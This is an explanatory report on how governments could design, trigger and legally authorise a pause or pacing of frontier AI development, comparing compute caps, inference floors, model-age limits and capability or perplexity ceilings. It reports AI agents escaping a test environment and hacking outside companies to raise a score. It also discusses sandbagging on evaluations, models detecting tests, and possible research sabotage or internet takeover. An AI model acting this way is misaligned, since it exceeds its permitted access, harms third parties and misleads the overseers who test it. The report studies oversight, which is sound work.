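# Government capacity to carry out and use a pause on frontier AI development

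## What a pause is and what a government needs to run one

A pause on frontier AI development is a temporary halt to improving the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government may order a pause, or the companies that build the models may agree to one among themselves. Existing models can stay in service, so people could keep using their current chatbots and coding tools while work on better ones stopped. "Frontier" means the most capable models at a given time, including models that a company uses only internally.

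### How companies build and use a frontier model

A frontier model begins as a large neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing and code, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant, so the developer then begins post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing software, a grader scores each attempt, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing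 power on each answer, although bigger pretraining runs still help.

Inference means running a finished model, and it is called external inference when the answers go to outside customers. Developers also run their newest models in-house, often before public release, which is the last stage. Part of that in-house use is AI R&D automation, meaning research on the next model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed in June 2026 that the model was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

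All of these steps use compute, the processing that AI chips do, which people measure in operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts operations into chip-hours and then into dollars. Take a training run of 10^26 operations on H800 chips, which peak at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chips sustain a quarter of that peak, each performs about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour, and the run needs about 112 million chip-hours. That is 50,000 chips running for a little over three months, which costs about $225 million at $2 per chip-hour. An inspector can count chips and hours far more easily than ideas, which is why many proposals for controlling AI development involve compute.

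The final training run, though, is a small part of what developers spend on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final runs of models it released. They estimate shares of 12.3% and 22.6% for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to small experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. The sample is only three companies, and the shares measure spending rather than computing operations. Still, an order that barred only large final runs would leave most research spending unaffected. Compute spending has since grown considerably. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion to compute for all purposes in 2026, about triple its 2025 budget.

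A government can therefore intervene in the supply of chips, the experiments and training runs, the internal use of a finished model, or its release. Release is the easiest to see from outside, but by then the company has had the model for some time, and harm can come earlier. A rule about what OpenAI may sell, for example, would not have covered a test that the company revealed in July 2026. The AI agents being tested (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

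### Pause, pacing and release block

OpenAI's reaction to the incident is a small example of a pause. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI did this for its own reasons and its competitors could carry on, but a pause ordered by the government would have to bind all of them at once. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes the simplest version, in which companies would have to use all their compute for external inference and leave idle any chips that customers did not need.

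Pacing slows the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Training would continue during the wait, but without help from the newest model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty. The difference between pausing and pacing can be a matter of degree. Lowering the AI Futures Project's figure from 100% to 70% would turn its pause into pacing, because companies would get some of their chips back for research.

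A release block stops a company from offering a finished model to the public but does not restrict training. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone (Fortune, 2026). Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI said that only customers the administration had approved, about 20 at first, could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Neither measure stopped the companies from training successor models.

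| Activity | Pause | Pacing | Release block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and training runs for better models | Stop | Continue within limits | Continue |
| Use of the newest model for AI research | Stops | Starts later, or under a cap | Continues |
| Sale of existing models | Continues | Continues | Continues, except for the blocked model |

Officials who confuse these measures could do the opposite of what they intend. For example, blocking only the release of models lets a company's internal models get further ahead of those the public or outside researchers can examine.

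### From the 2023 letter to Amodei's essay

The public debate took off with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. Its signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The institute added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research, and systems already on the market, could continue. More than 30,000 people signed (Aguirre, *The Pause Letter*, 2024), but no coordinated pause followed. In 2025 the institute gathered over 130,000 signatures for a stronger demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists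 broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

AI companies took up the idea of a pause in 2026. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated mechanism through which developers and governments could slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Quartz reported the company's warning that AI was moving toward the ability to improve itself without human involvement. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out in late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The statement's page lists 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies as signers, while *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a slightly higher count in its title. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

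They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. This was less than the signers of 2023 had asked for, since they did not call for anyone to slow down yet. They argued that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown.

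In September, Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and if unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, although the Hugging Face incident had hurt no one and cost little, he worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same disregard for limits might take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

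He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the plan, though Hassabis thought parts of it needed another look. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called the plan fearmongering.

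Amodei still does not advocate a pause. He wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting model training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He argued that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that careful developers can build it safely. Money is also at stake, since roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios.

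Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei. The group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, both to buy time to negotiate an international slowdown and to show China that the US is serious. If China proved determined to race regardless, the US would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. They disagree largely because Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland expects the safety work to take many years, longer than any lead the US has over China. Lifland therefore thinks a slowdown by one country cannot be enough.

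Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, takes a position somewhere between them. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself, and he argues for "building the brakes" so that governments have the option to stop if stronger evidence of danger arrives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects instead to who would control the pace. Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf doubts that such an industry should police itself. If he is right, governments would have to police it, and they would need much more than the will to do so.

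### What a government must have

A government first needs a rule that a company's engineers and a government inspector would interpret the same way. "More powerful than GPT-4" was adequate for an open letter, but nobody knows exactly how powerful a model is until after it is trained, which is too late for an order meant to prevent that training. The 100% inference rule avoids this problem because it relies on counting chips rather than judging models. But the AI Futures Project concedes that companies could stockpile training data in advance, and that their staff would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

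A government also needs the legal power to impose a pause. The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could require pacing today with essentially no further preparation. The events of June 2026 give that view some support, because Anthropic complied within days of unveiling its models, but those events concerned access to finished products. An executive order that month set up federal vetting of new models for up to 30 days before release and described companies' participation as voluntary. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote one of the AI regulation bills in Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." A pause would cost companies much more than a delayed launch, so they would have far more reason to fight it in court.

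The government must also be able to check compliance, because a company that cheats in secret gains on every rival that obeys. The AI Futures Project suggests that staff interviews and whistleblower protections might suffice if penalties are harsh, though it would prefer auditors inside the companies. Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, and Altman has promised the same for OpenAI. Auditors and evaluators inside a company can compare its claims about its chips with what the chips are doing. Improvements in algorithms are harder to detect, and Carlsmith points out that if they continue during a pause, any compute that inspectors miss becomes more powerful over time.

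Checking requires expert staff who can look at a record of what an AI model did and decide whether it was research on the next model or ordinary office work. They also have to judge whether a model is dangerous, which has become harder as models more often distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The block on Fable 5 showed how vulnerable a government is when outside experts dispute its judgment. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity specialist at Stanford, read an analysis of Amazon's research on the model and said he found no risk in it that other publicly available models did not already pose.

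Finally, a government needs a plan for using the time a pause gains and for ending the pause. Amodei says a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra months, since the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He thinks today's models give researchers plenty to study in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend and to tell whether they do. Carlsmith separates "red-lighting," which halts progress, from "green-lighting," which approves further steps once they are safe enough. He expects green-lighting to be harder to design, especially between countries that do not want to share their algorithms. A government could start with the halt and plan the rest later, but it would have little time to do so if some development continued despite the halt.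 Chips and ideas that accumulate during the pause (a compute overhang) could also produce a sudden jump in capability as soon as the order lapses.

Three public bodies would be the natural starting point for this work. In the US it would fall first to CAISSI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models and was called CAISI until 2026. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models, but it depends on American companies to provide them. White reported that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House has asked for US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tests them.

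## Writing the order: what must stop, and what sets it off

A pause order could limit the size of training runs, how a company divides its chips, the age of the models that help with research, or how well a model performs. Officials also have to decide what event triggers the order.

### Banning large training runs

The most familiar rule is a compute threshold, which would forbid any training run above a set number of operations. Governments already use such thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, but not to ban anything. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's frontier AI law also uses 10^26 and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual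 revenue.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, treats training compute as a proxy for the risk a system poses. This is convenient because a company can calculate the compute before a run begins, from the number of chips, their speed and the planned duration, and an inspector can then repeat the calculation.

But a fixed limit goes out of date quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 released models will have passed 10^25 operations, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. Officials who want to stop only the frontier could set the limit relative to the largest run so far. Under the same forecast, about 14 to 16 models would be within a factor of ten of that run in the coming years. The regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, including runs that companies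 have not announced. Once a pause began, nobody could legally carry out a larger run, so the limit would stay the same.

Engineers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose a ban starts at 10^26 operations, and over the next year developers make training three times as efficient. A run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations could then legally produce roughly the model that used to need 3 × 10^26. A company could also split the work by training one model just under the limit, using it to write training data for another, and counting the two separately. To prevent this splitting, the order would have to apply the limit to all the computation that goes into a model, including post-training and the generation of its training data.

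Another gap is the compute that models use while answering. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that thresholds may become less useful as more of a model's performance comes from inference. It adds that if developers put this extra inference into training instead, governments may learn less about the best models. Denain and Wu's figures also imply that a threshold would not restrict most research spending. A compute threshold alone would therefore slow frontier development but not stop it.

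### Dividing up the chips

Requiring companies to spend all their compute on external inference comes much closer to a full stop. The regulator measures chip-hours and checks only whether each chip is being used to serve customers. Companies can measure this most easily because they hold the records, and some have begun to publish such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates compute and says that outside evaluators will monitor the figures.

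A company could obey this rule and still get research done through its customers. An outside firm could use the company's model to generate and grade training data, then sell that data to the company for use after the pause. The company could also save its customers' conversations and train on them later. The AI Futures Project would prevent both by having companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data. An inspector would also need to know who the customers are, because a "customer" that the company controls could continue the company's research.

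A rule that 100% of compute must serve customers would need at least one exception. Companies run classifiers, which are smaller models that monitor for misuse such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Classifiers don't serve customers, so under a literal reading of the rule, companies would have to switch them off. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company's allocation in which classifiers use 4% of compute, serving customers uses 19%, and research to improve capabilities uses 64%. Another 7% is idle, including spare chips and racks that have not started work. The order could exempt monitoring, but someone would then have to check that the exempt chips are really used for it.

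A floor of 70% is less strict, since it leaves 30% of compute for other work. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal combined it with a minimum for openly published safety research, which left 5% for improving capabilities. Without that second requirement, a company could put the whole 30% into capabilities, and the floor might achieve little. A company with a million chips that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, uses 640,000 chips for that research. If it tripled its fleet over the next year while meeting the 70% floor, it could use 900,000, an increase of about 40% under a rule meant to slow capabilities research. A limit on the absolute number of chips would prevent this.

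A company could also meet a 70% floor counted in chip-hours by giving its customers the old chips. Suppose 70 of every 100 chips are old and the other 30 are three times as fast. The old chips do 70 units of work and the fast ones do 90, so 56% of the company's computing power is still available for research. Larsen and Dean avoid this by converting all chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

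Larsen and Dean's own rule, from November 2026, directly limits capabilities research to 15% of compute. If the fleet stayed the same size, that would cut the 64% in their example by about three-quarters. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year. The cap would be harder to enforce than an inference floor, because an inspector would have to decide what an experiment is for, not just tell customers from everyone else. Larsen and Dean count any compute that improves capabilities at all towards the cap, even if it also helps safety, and admit that they cannot precisely define capabilities research.

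### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

Another approach restricts who or what does the research, rather than restricting chips. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that only models that finished training at least nine months earlier should be allowed to conduct or assist AI research. Amodei has proposed a much shorter legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days.

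The date on which training finished can be hard to determine, because developers keep training their models after the first version works. A company could call a model old because it pretrained the network ten months ago, even if it improved the model with reinforcement learning last week. But if every change reset the date, a minor bug fix would put a model out of use for nine months. The order would have to specify which changes make a model new.

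Inspectors would also have to decide whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this with some practice. Yet an engineer could ask the newest model for help with seemingly ordinary software that speeds up training, or have it plan an experiment for an older model to carry out. Exceptions for safety research and testing would be desirable, but they would give companies more ways to hide forbidden work. If these problems made the rule too hard to enforce, the regulator could ban AI assistance in research altogether, which would remove the need to determine a model's age.

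The age limit has some advantages over chip rules. It delays when a model could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its goals. It also means the public could be using a model before the developer uses it for research, which reverses the problem a release block creates. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research have less reason to object, because if they are right, the rule would do companies little harm.

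### Why the two kinds of rule slow different stages

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project modeled both a compute split and a nine-month age limit. For the compute split, it assumed that the rules begin at Automated Coder, its name for the full automation of software engineering. Companies then spend 70% of their compute on external inference, 25% on transparent safety research and 5% on capabilities research. The group assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities research, so in effect it modeled a 90% inference floor with 10% left for capabilities. It ran the model with the median assumptions of two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

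The age limit allowed faster progress than the compute split at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that without any rule, AI would take 12 months to reach a first milestone, 6 more to reach a second and 3 more to reach a third, speeding up because AI does a growing share of the research. If a cut in research compute makes every stage take three times as long, it adds 24 months to the first stage, 12 to the second and 6 to the third, so more than half of the added time comes before the first milestone.

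An age limit has the opposite pattern, because it holds progress back more as progress gets faster. If models become twice as useful for research every nine months, a nine-month-old model is half as useful as the newest one, and the company loses relatively little. If their usefulness doubles every three months, the nine-month-old model is an eighth as useful, and if it doubles every month, the old model is about 1/500 as useful.

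The AI Futures Project would rather have the extra time late, because it thinks the danger is greatest then and more capable models could help more with alignment research. That favors an age limit over a fixed share of compute, though the group thinks well-run limits based on assessed risk would beat both. It also sees one reason to want the time early. If a company's security is poor, rivals can steal or copy whatever it builds, so staying at a lower capability level for longer limits what they can take. The group's modeling rests on its view that AI will dramatically speed up its own development. If that acceleration is mild, the age limit would do much less.

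### Ceilings on capability

Some officials may prefer to limit what models can do and leave the companies to decide how to stay below the limit. They would need a single number for capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it uses item response theory, a method for comparing people who took different exams. In a common version of this method, a model with ability θ, facing a test of difficulty b, has an expected score of

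1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a is how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model two units better should score 88%. Statisticians estimate the abilities and difficulties together from all the available results, so not every model has to take every test.

A government tester could calculate the index only with access to models that companies have not released. To avoid learning the score too late, a regulator could require tests at intervals during training and order the company to stop when the score reaches the ceiling. A general index might still obscure the most relevant ability, since a model could be mediocre at history and superb at AI research. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests concentrating the index on dangerous abilities and adding private tests that companies cannot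 prepare for.

Most obviously, a company could cheat by training a model to do badly when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project expects that inspectors could often detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks and seeing whether hidden skill appears. Automated auditors could also search the company's research records for attempts to train a model to underperform. But a company might not need to cheat. A model can score higher with more time to reason or better software tools, so unless the order specifies those conditions, a company could test its model with few resources and use it with many.

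### Ceilings on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by a more basic measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining (Pachocki, 2026). To calculate it, a tester gives the model some text and records the probability it assigned to each piece that came next. The log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower figure means better prediction.

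OpenAI's figures, as summarized in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37% on a typical guess, GPT-4 about 40%, and the model at 0.76 about 47%. A ceiling at 0.70 would correspond to about 50%. It would still permit a substantial improvement, because the step from 0.76 to 0.70 is three-quarters as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

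Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. For a regulator, perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because it also reflects gains in pretraining efficiency. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, which evaluates frontier models, who made this point but doubted that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

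In December, Anthropic's chief science officer raised three objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's own version of the capability index:

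| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to something in the test text, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector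 would notice that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it divides text into pieces, or trained its model to predict several pieces at once, since it might have good reasons to do so. Larsen and colleagues think that competent auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks its models practice on) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods,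 which would add to the compute overhang. Larsen and colleagues share that worry but point out that nearly every rule for slowing AI creates some overhang.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity leaves out advances after pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the loss values. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared test dataset. They are more concerned about advances after pretraining, because they find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further post-training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, companies could reach the most dangerous stage without breaching the ceiling.

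They still support the proposal, because a flawed common standard could improve over time and companies currently have none. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would fill the gap but are much harder to measure than loss.

### How easily companies could game these rules

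*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts the proposals into three types. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, safety gates require companies to meet a standard before they continue, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. Compute thresholds and inference floors are input limits. A ceiling on capability or perplexity would be a speed limit if the government raised it by a set amount every six months. It would be a safety gate if the government raised it only once companies could show that they understand their models, as Pachocki suggests.

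Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also "fairly easy to game." The examples of old chips and growing fleets support this. Both problems have simple remedies, but more efficient algorithms do not.

The AI Futures Project thinks the crudeness of chip rules is an advantage, because rules that apply equally to every frontier company are hard for a government to use to punish one it dislikes. A company could still bribe officials to ignore forbidden work, but investigators could prove that more easily than bias in an expert's risk assessment. In June 2026, officials were deciding company by company who could use new models, so this protection may matter as much to companies as the technical details.

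Leicht would use all three types in sequence. But he expects alarmed politicians to ask for a clever method and, if nobody has one ready, to use a blunt one, such as shutting down a lab or sending all compute to external inference. If officials draft only the ideal rule, the government might therefore adopt a much cruder one.

### What should set off the order

The simplest trigger is a date. If a law set limits that applied from January 1, nobody would need to judge whether AI had become dangerous enough to justify them. But companies would also know the date, and could rush to finish training runs and generate as much data as possible in the preceding months. A long notice period might therefore speed up the development that the order was meant to stop.

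A trigger based on a capability finding ties the pause more closely to the danger. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes such a scheme. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and tell the other developers, which would pause related work too. They would then study the problem and resume once they had adequate safeguards. The paper considers versions ranging from a voluntary arrangement under public pressure to a legal requirement. Because its rivals would also pause, a company that reported a failure would not fall behind them. But it would still lose time and money, so it would have some reason to avoid the most revealing tests.

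Incidents are harder to dispute. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, nobody had to argue about whether such an escape was possible. A government could order a pause after any escape that reached outside computers. But a company that expects a report to lead to an order may be slow to make one, and this trigger cannot help if the first serious incident is irreversible. The government would also need to set the threshold above minor breaches, which might otherwise force it to stop the whole industry several times a year, but below disasters, because waiting for one would mean acting too late.

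The AI Futures Project is confident that governments should slow the frontier aggressively by the time AI fully automates coding. It defines this milestone, Automated Coder, as the point where a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. In August 2026 the team's median forecasts for the milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. The definition is clear, but it describes a choice that no company has to make. A regulator could measure the share of code that AI writes, but a company whose models write more than 80% of its code may still depend heavily on engineers for the rest.

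METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard this kind of question is even for well-placed outsiders. METR had extensive access to the company and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. Officials could be in a worse position if they had to defend a pause in court with evidence that they could not publish and that experts interpreted differently.

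Full automation of coding might also be too late a trigger. In one example, the AI Futures Project assumes that without a slowdown, AI would take 18 months to go from the Automated Coder milestone to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the government needed six months to establish that coding was fully automated and three more to issue the order, half of that time would be gone. The group warns that by the time everyone agrees Automated Coder has arrived, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones.

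A government that plans to wait might change its mind and never act. Starting early would also give officials practice and set a precedent that makes a later, stricter order easier. Larsen and colleagues add that there are already grounds for slowing down, because alignment and companies' security are inadequate and society is not ready for AI that improves itself.

The case for waiting is that a pause can last only so long, so a government should save it for when it is most valuable. The AI Futures Project estimated that if the US halted, China would take about a year to catch up. If the US used some of that time in 2027, it would have less left for later, when researchers might have better models to study and more capable AI to help them. Leicht thinks halting progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. The case for waiting is weaker if China can easily steal from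 American companies, because racing ahead would then give it better models to steal, while a slower pace would give the companies time to improve their security.

In August, members of the AI Futures Project all wanted to test moderate limits immediately, but they disagreed about whether to begin aggressive limits at once. Some thought that would be clearly good, and others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good. By December, Lifland was arguing on the group's behalf for a pause as soon as possible. A law could start with moderate limits by requiring companies, from a fixed date, to report how they use their chips and meet a mild inference floor. It could then tighten the floor automatically after a serious incident or a specified test result, so that officials would not have to design the order during a crisis.

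Whichever trigger officials choose, they should be realistic about which rule their staff can apply. The table lists the rules roughly in order of how much technical judgment they need, from least to most.

| Rule | What inspectors measure | What they have to judge | Technical judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute to external inference | Chip-hours spent on customers | Whether customers are genuine, and whether their data comes back for training | Low |
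| Ban on runs above a compute threshold | Operations in each run | Which runs and data count toward the same model | Low to medium |
| 70% external-inference floor | Chip-hours, adjusted for chip speed | The same as for the 100% rule, plus how to compare different chips | Medium |
| Perplexity ceiling | Loss on a shared test dataset | Whether unusual training choices conceal a stronger model | Medium to high |
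| Nine-month age limit | Training dates and records of model use | Which updates make a model new, and which tasks are AI research | High |
| Capability-index ceiling | Results on many benchmarks | Which abilities matter, and whether a model is underperforming on purpose | High |

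## Finding the legal power to order a pause

An inspector who finds a company breaking a 70% inference floor can act only if a law makes the floor binding. Officials looking for such a law tend to confuse three powers. The first is the power to demand information, such as what a company is training and how its tests went. The second is the power to block a release, which keeps a finished model from customers. The third is power over development and internal use. Only the third allows officials to impose a pause, and as of December 2026 no law in the US, the EU or the UK clearly grants it.

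| Government | Demand information | Block a release | Stop training or internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Industry surveys under the Defense Production Act, otherwise voluntary | Export controls, as in June 2026 | No clear power |
| California | Yes, under SB 53 | Not under SB 53 | Not under SB 53 |
| European Union | Yes, with fines | Yes, within the EU market | No express power |
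| United Kingdom | Voluntary | No power specific to AI | General emergency powers, never tried on AI |

Legislators have often started by gathering information. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an early U.S. federal testing bill, aimed to give Congress test data for deciding how to oversee AI. Starting this way is sensible if there is plenty of time, but an official who has to stop a training run this month needs a legal power that already exists.

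### What a president could do without Congress

The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could require pacing today. This is true only if an existing statute can be read broadly enough to authorize it.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is an obvious candidate. It allows the president to collect information from industry, to put defense orders ahead of private ones, and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. President Biden relied on the information power for the 2023 reporting order that President Trump later revoked. No court ever ruled on that order, which remains a precedent for requiring companies to report on training runs but not for making them stop.

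A government lawyer could instead argue that the allocation power lets the president allocate AI chips to external inference. But Congress wrote that power to get scarce goods to the military. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the military cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. AI chips may well be scarce, but it is harder to see how leaving them idle meets a defense need. An order that moved them to a defensive task, such as finding flaws in military software, would therefore fit the statute better than a plain halt. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

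The Defense Production Act may be more useful for a pause that companies want. Competitors who agree to slow down risk an antitrust suit. Section 708 of the act lets the president approve a voluntary agreement that helps national defense, and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section during the Covid-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. Because these agreements are voluntary, the government could not use the section to force a company to join a pause.

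The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies only to threats that come largely from abroad. Once the president declares an emergency over such a threat, he can prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, such as buying chips from Taiwan or selling model access to customers in Dubai. This power may not cover an American company that trains a model for its own use on chips it already owns. Courts have read the statute narrowly. In 2020 judges stopped Trump from using it to ban TikTok, partly because the statute protects the exchange of informational materials, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorize tariffs. But when Congress passed a law forcing TikTok's owner to sell the app or lose the US market, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law. The TikTok cases give anyone planning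 a pause a strong reason to go to Congress first.

Export controls have already worked once, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They restrict transfers to foreigners, including foreign nationals inside the US. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, which makes the controls attractive to an administration that wants to act quickly. The Commerce Department could, for instance, require a license before a company shows its training code to foreign staff. American staff could carry on training, and the companies with the most foreign employees would slow the most, whether or not their models were the most dangerous.

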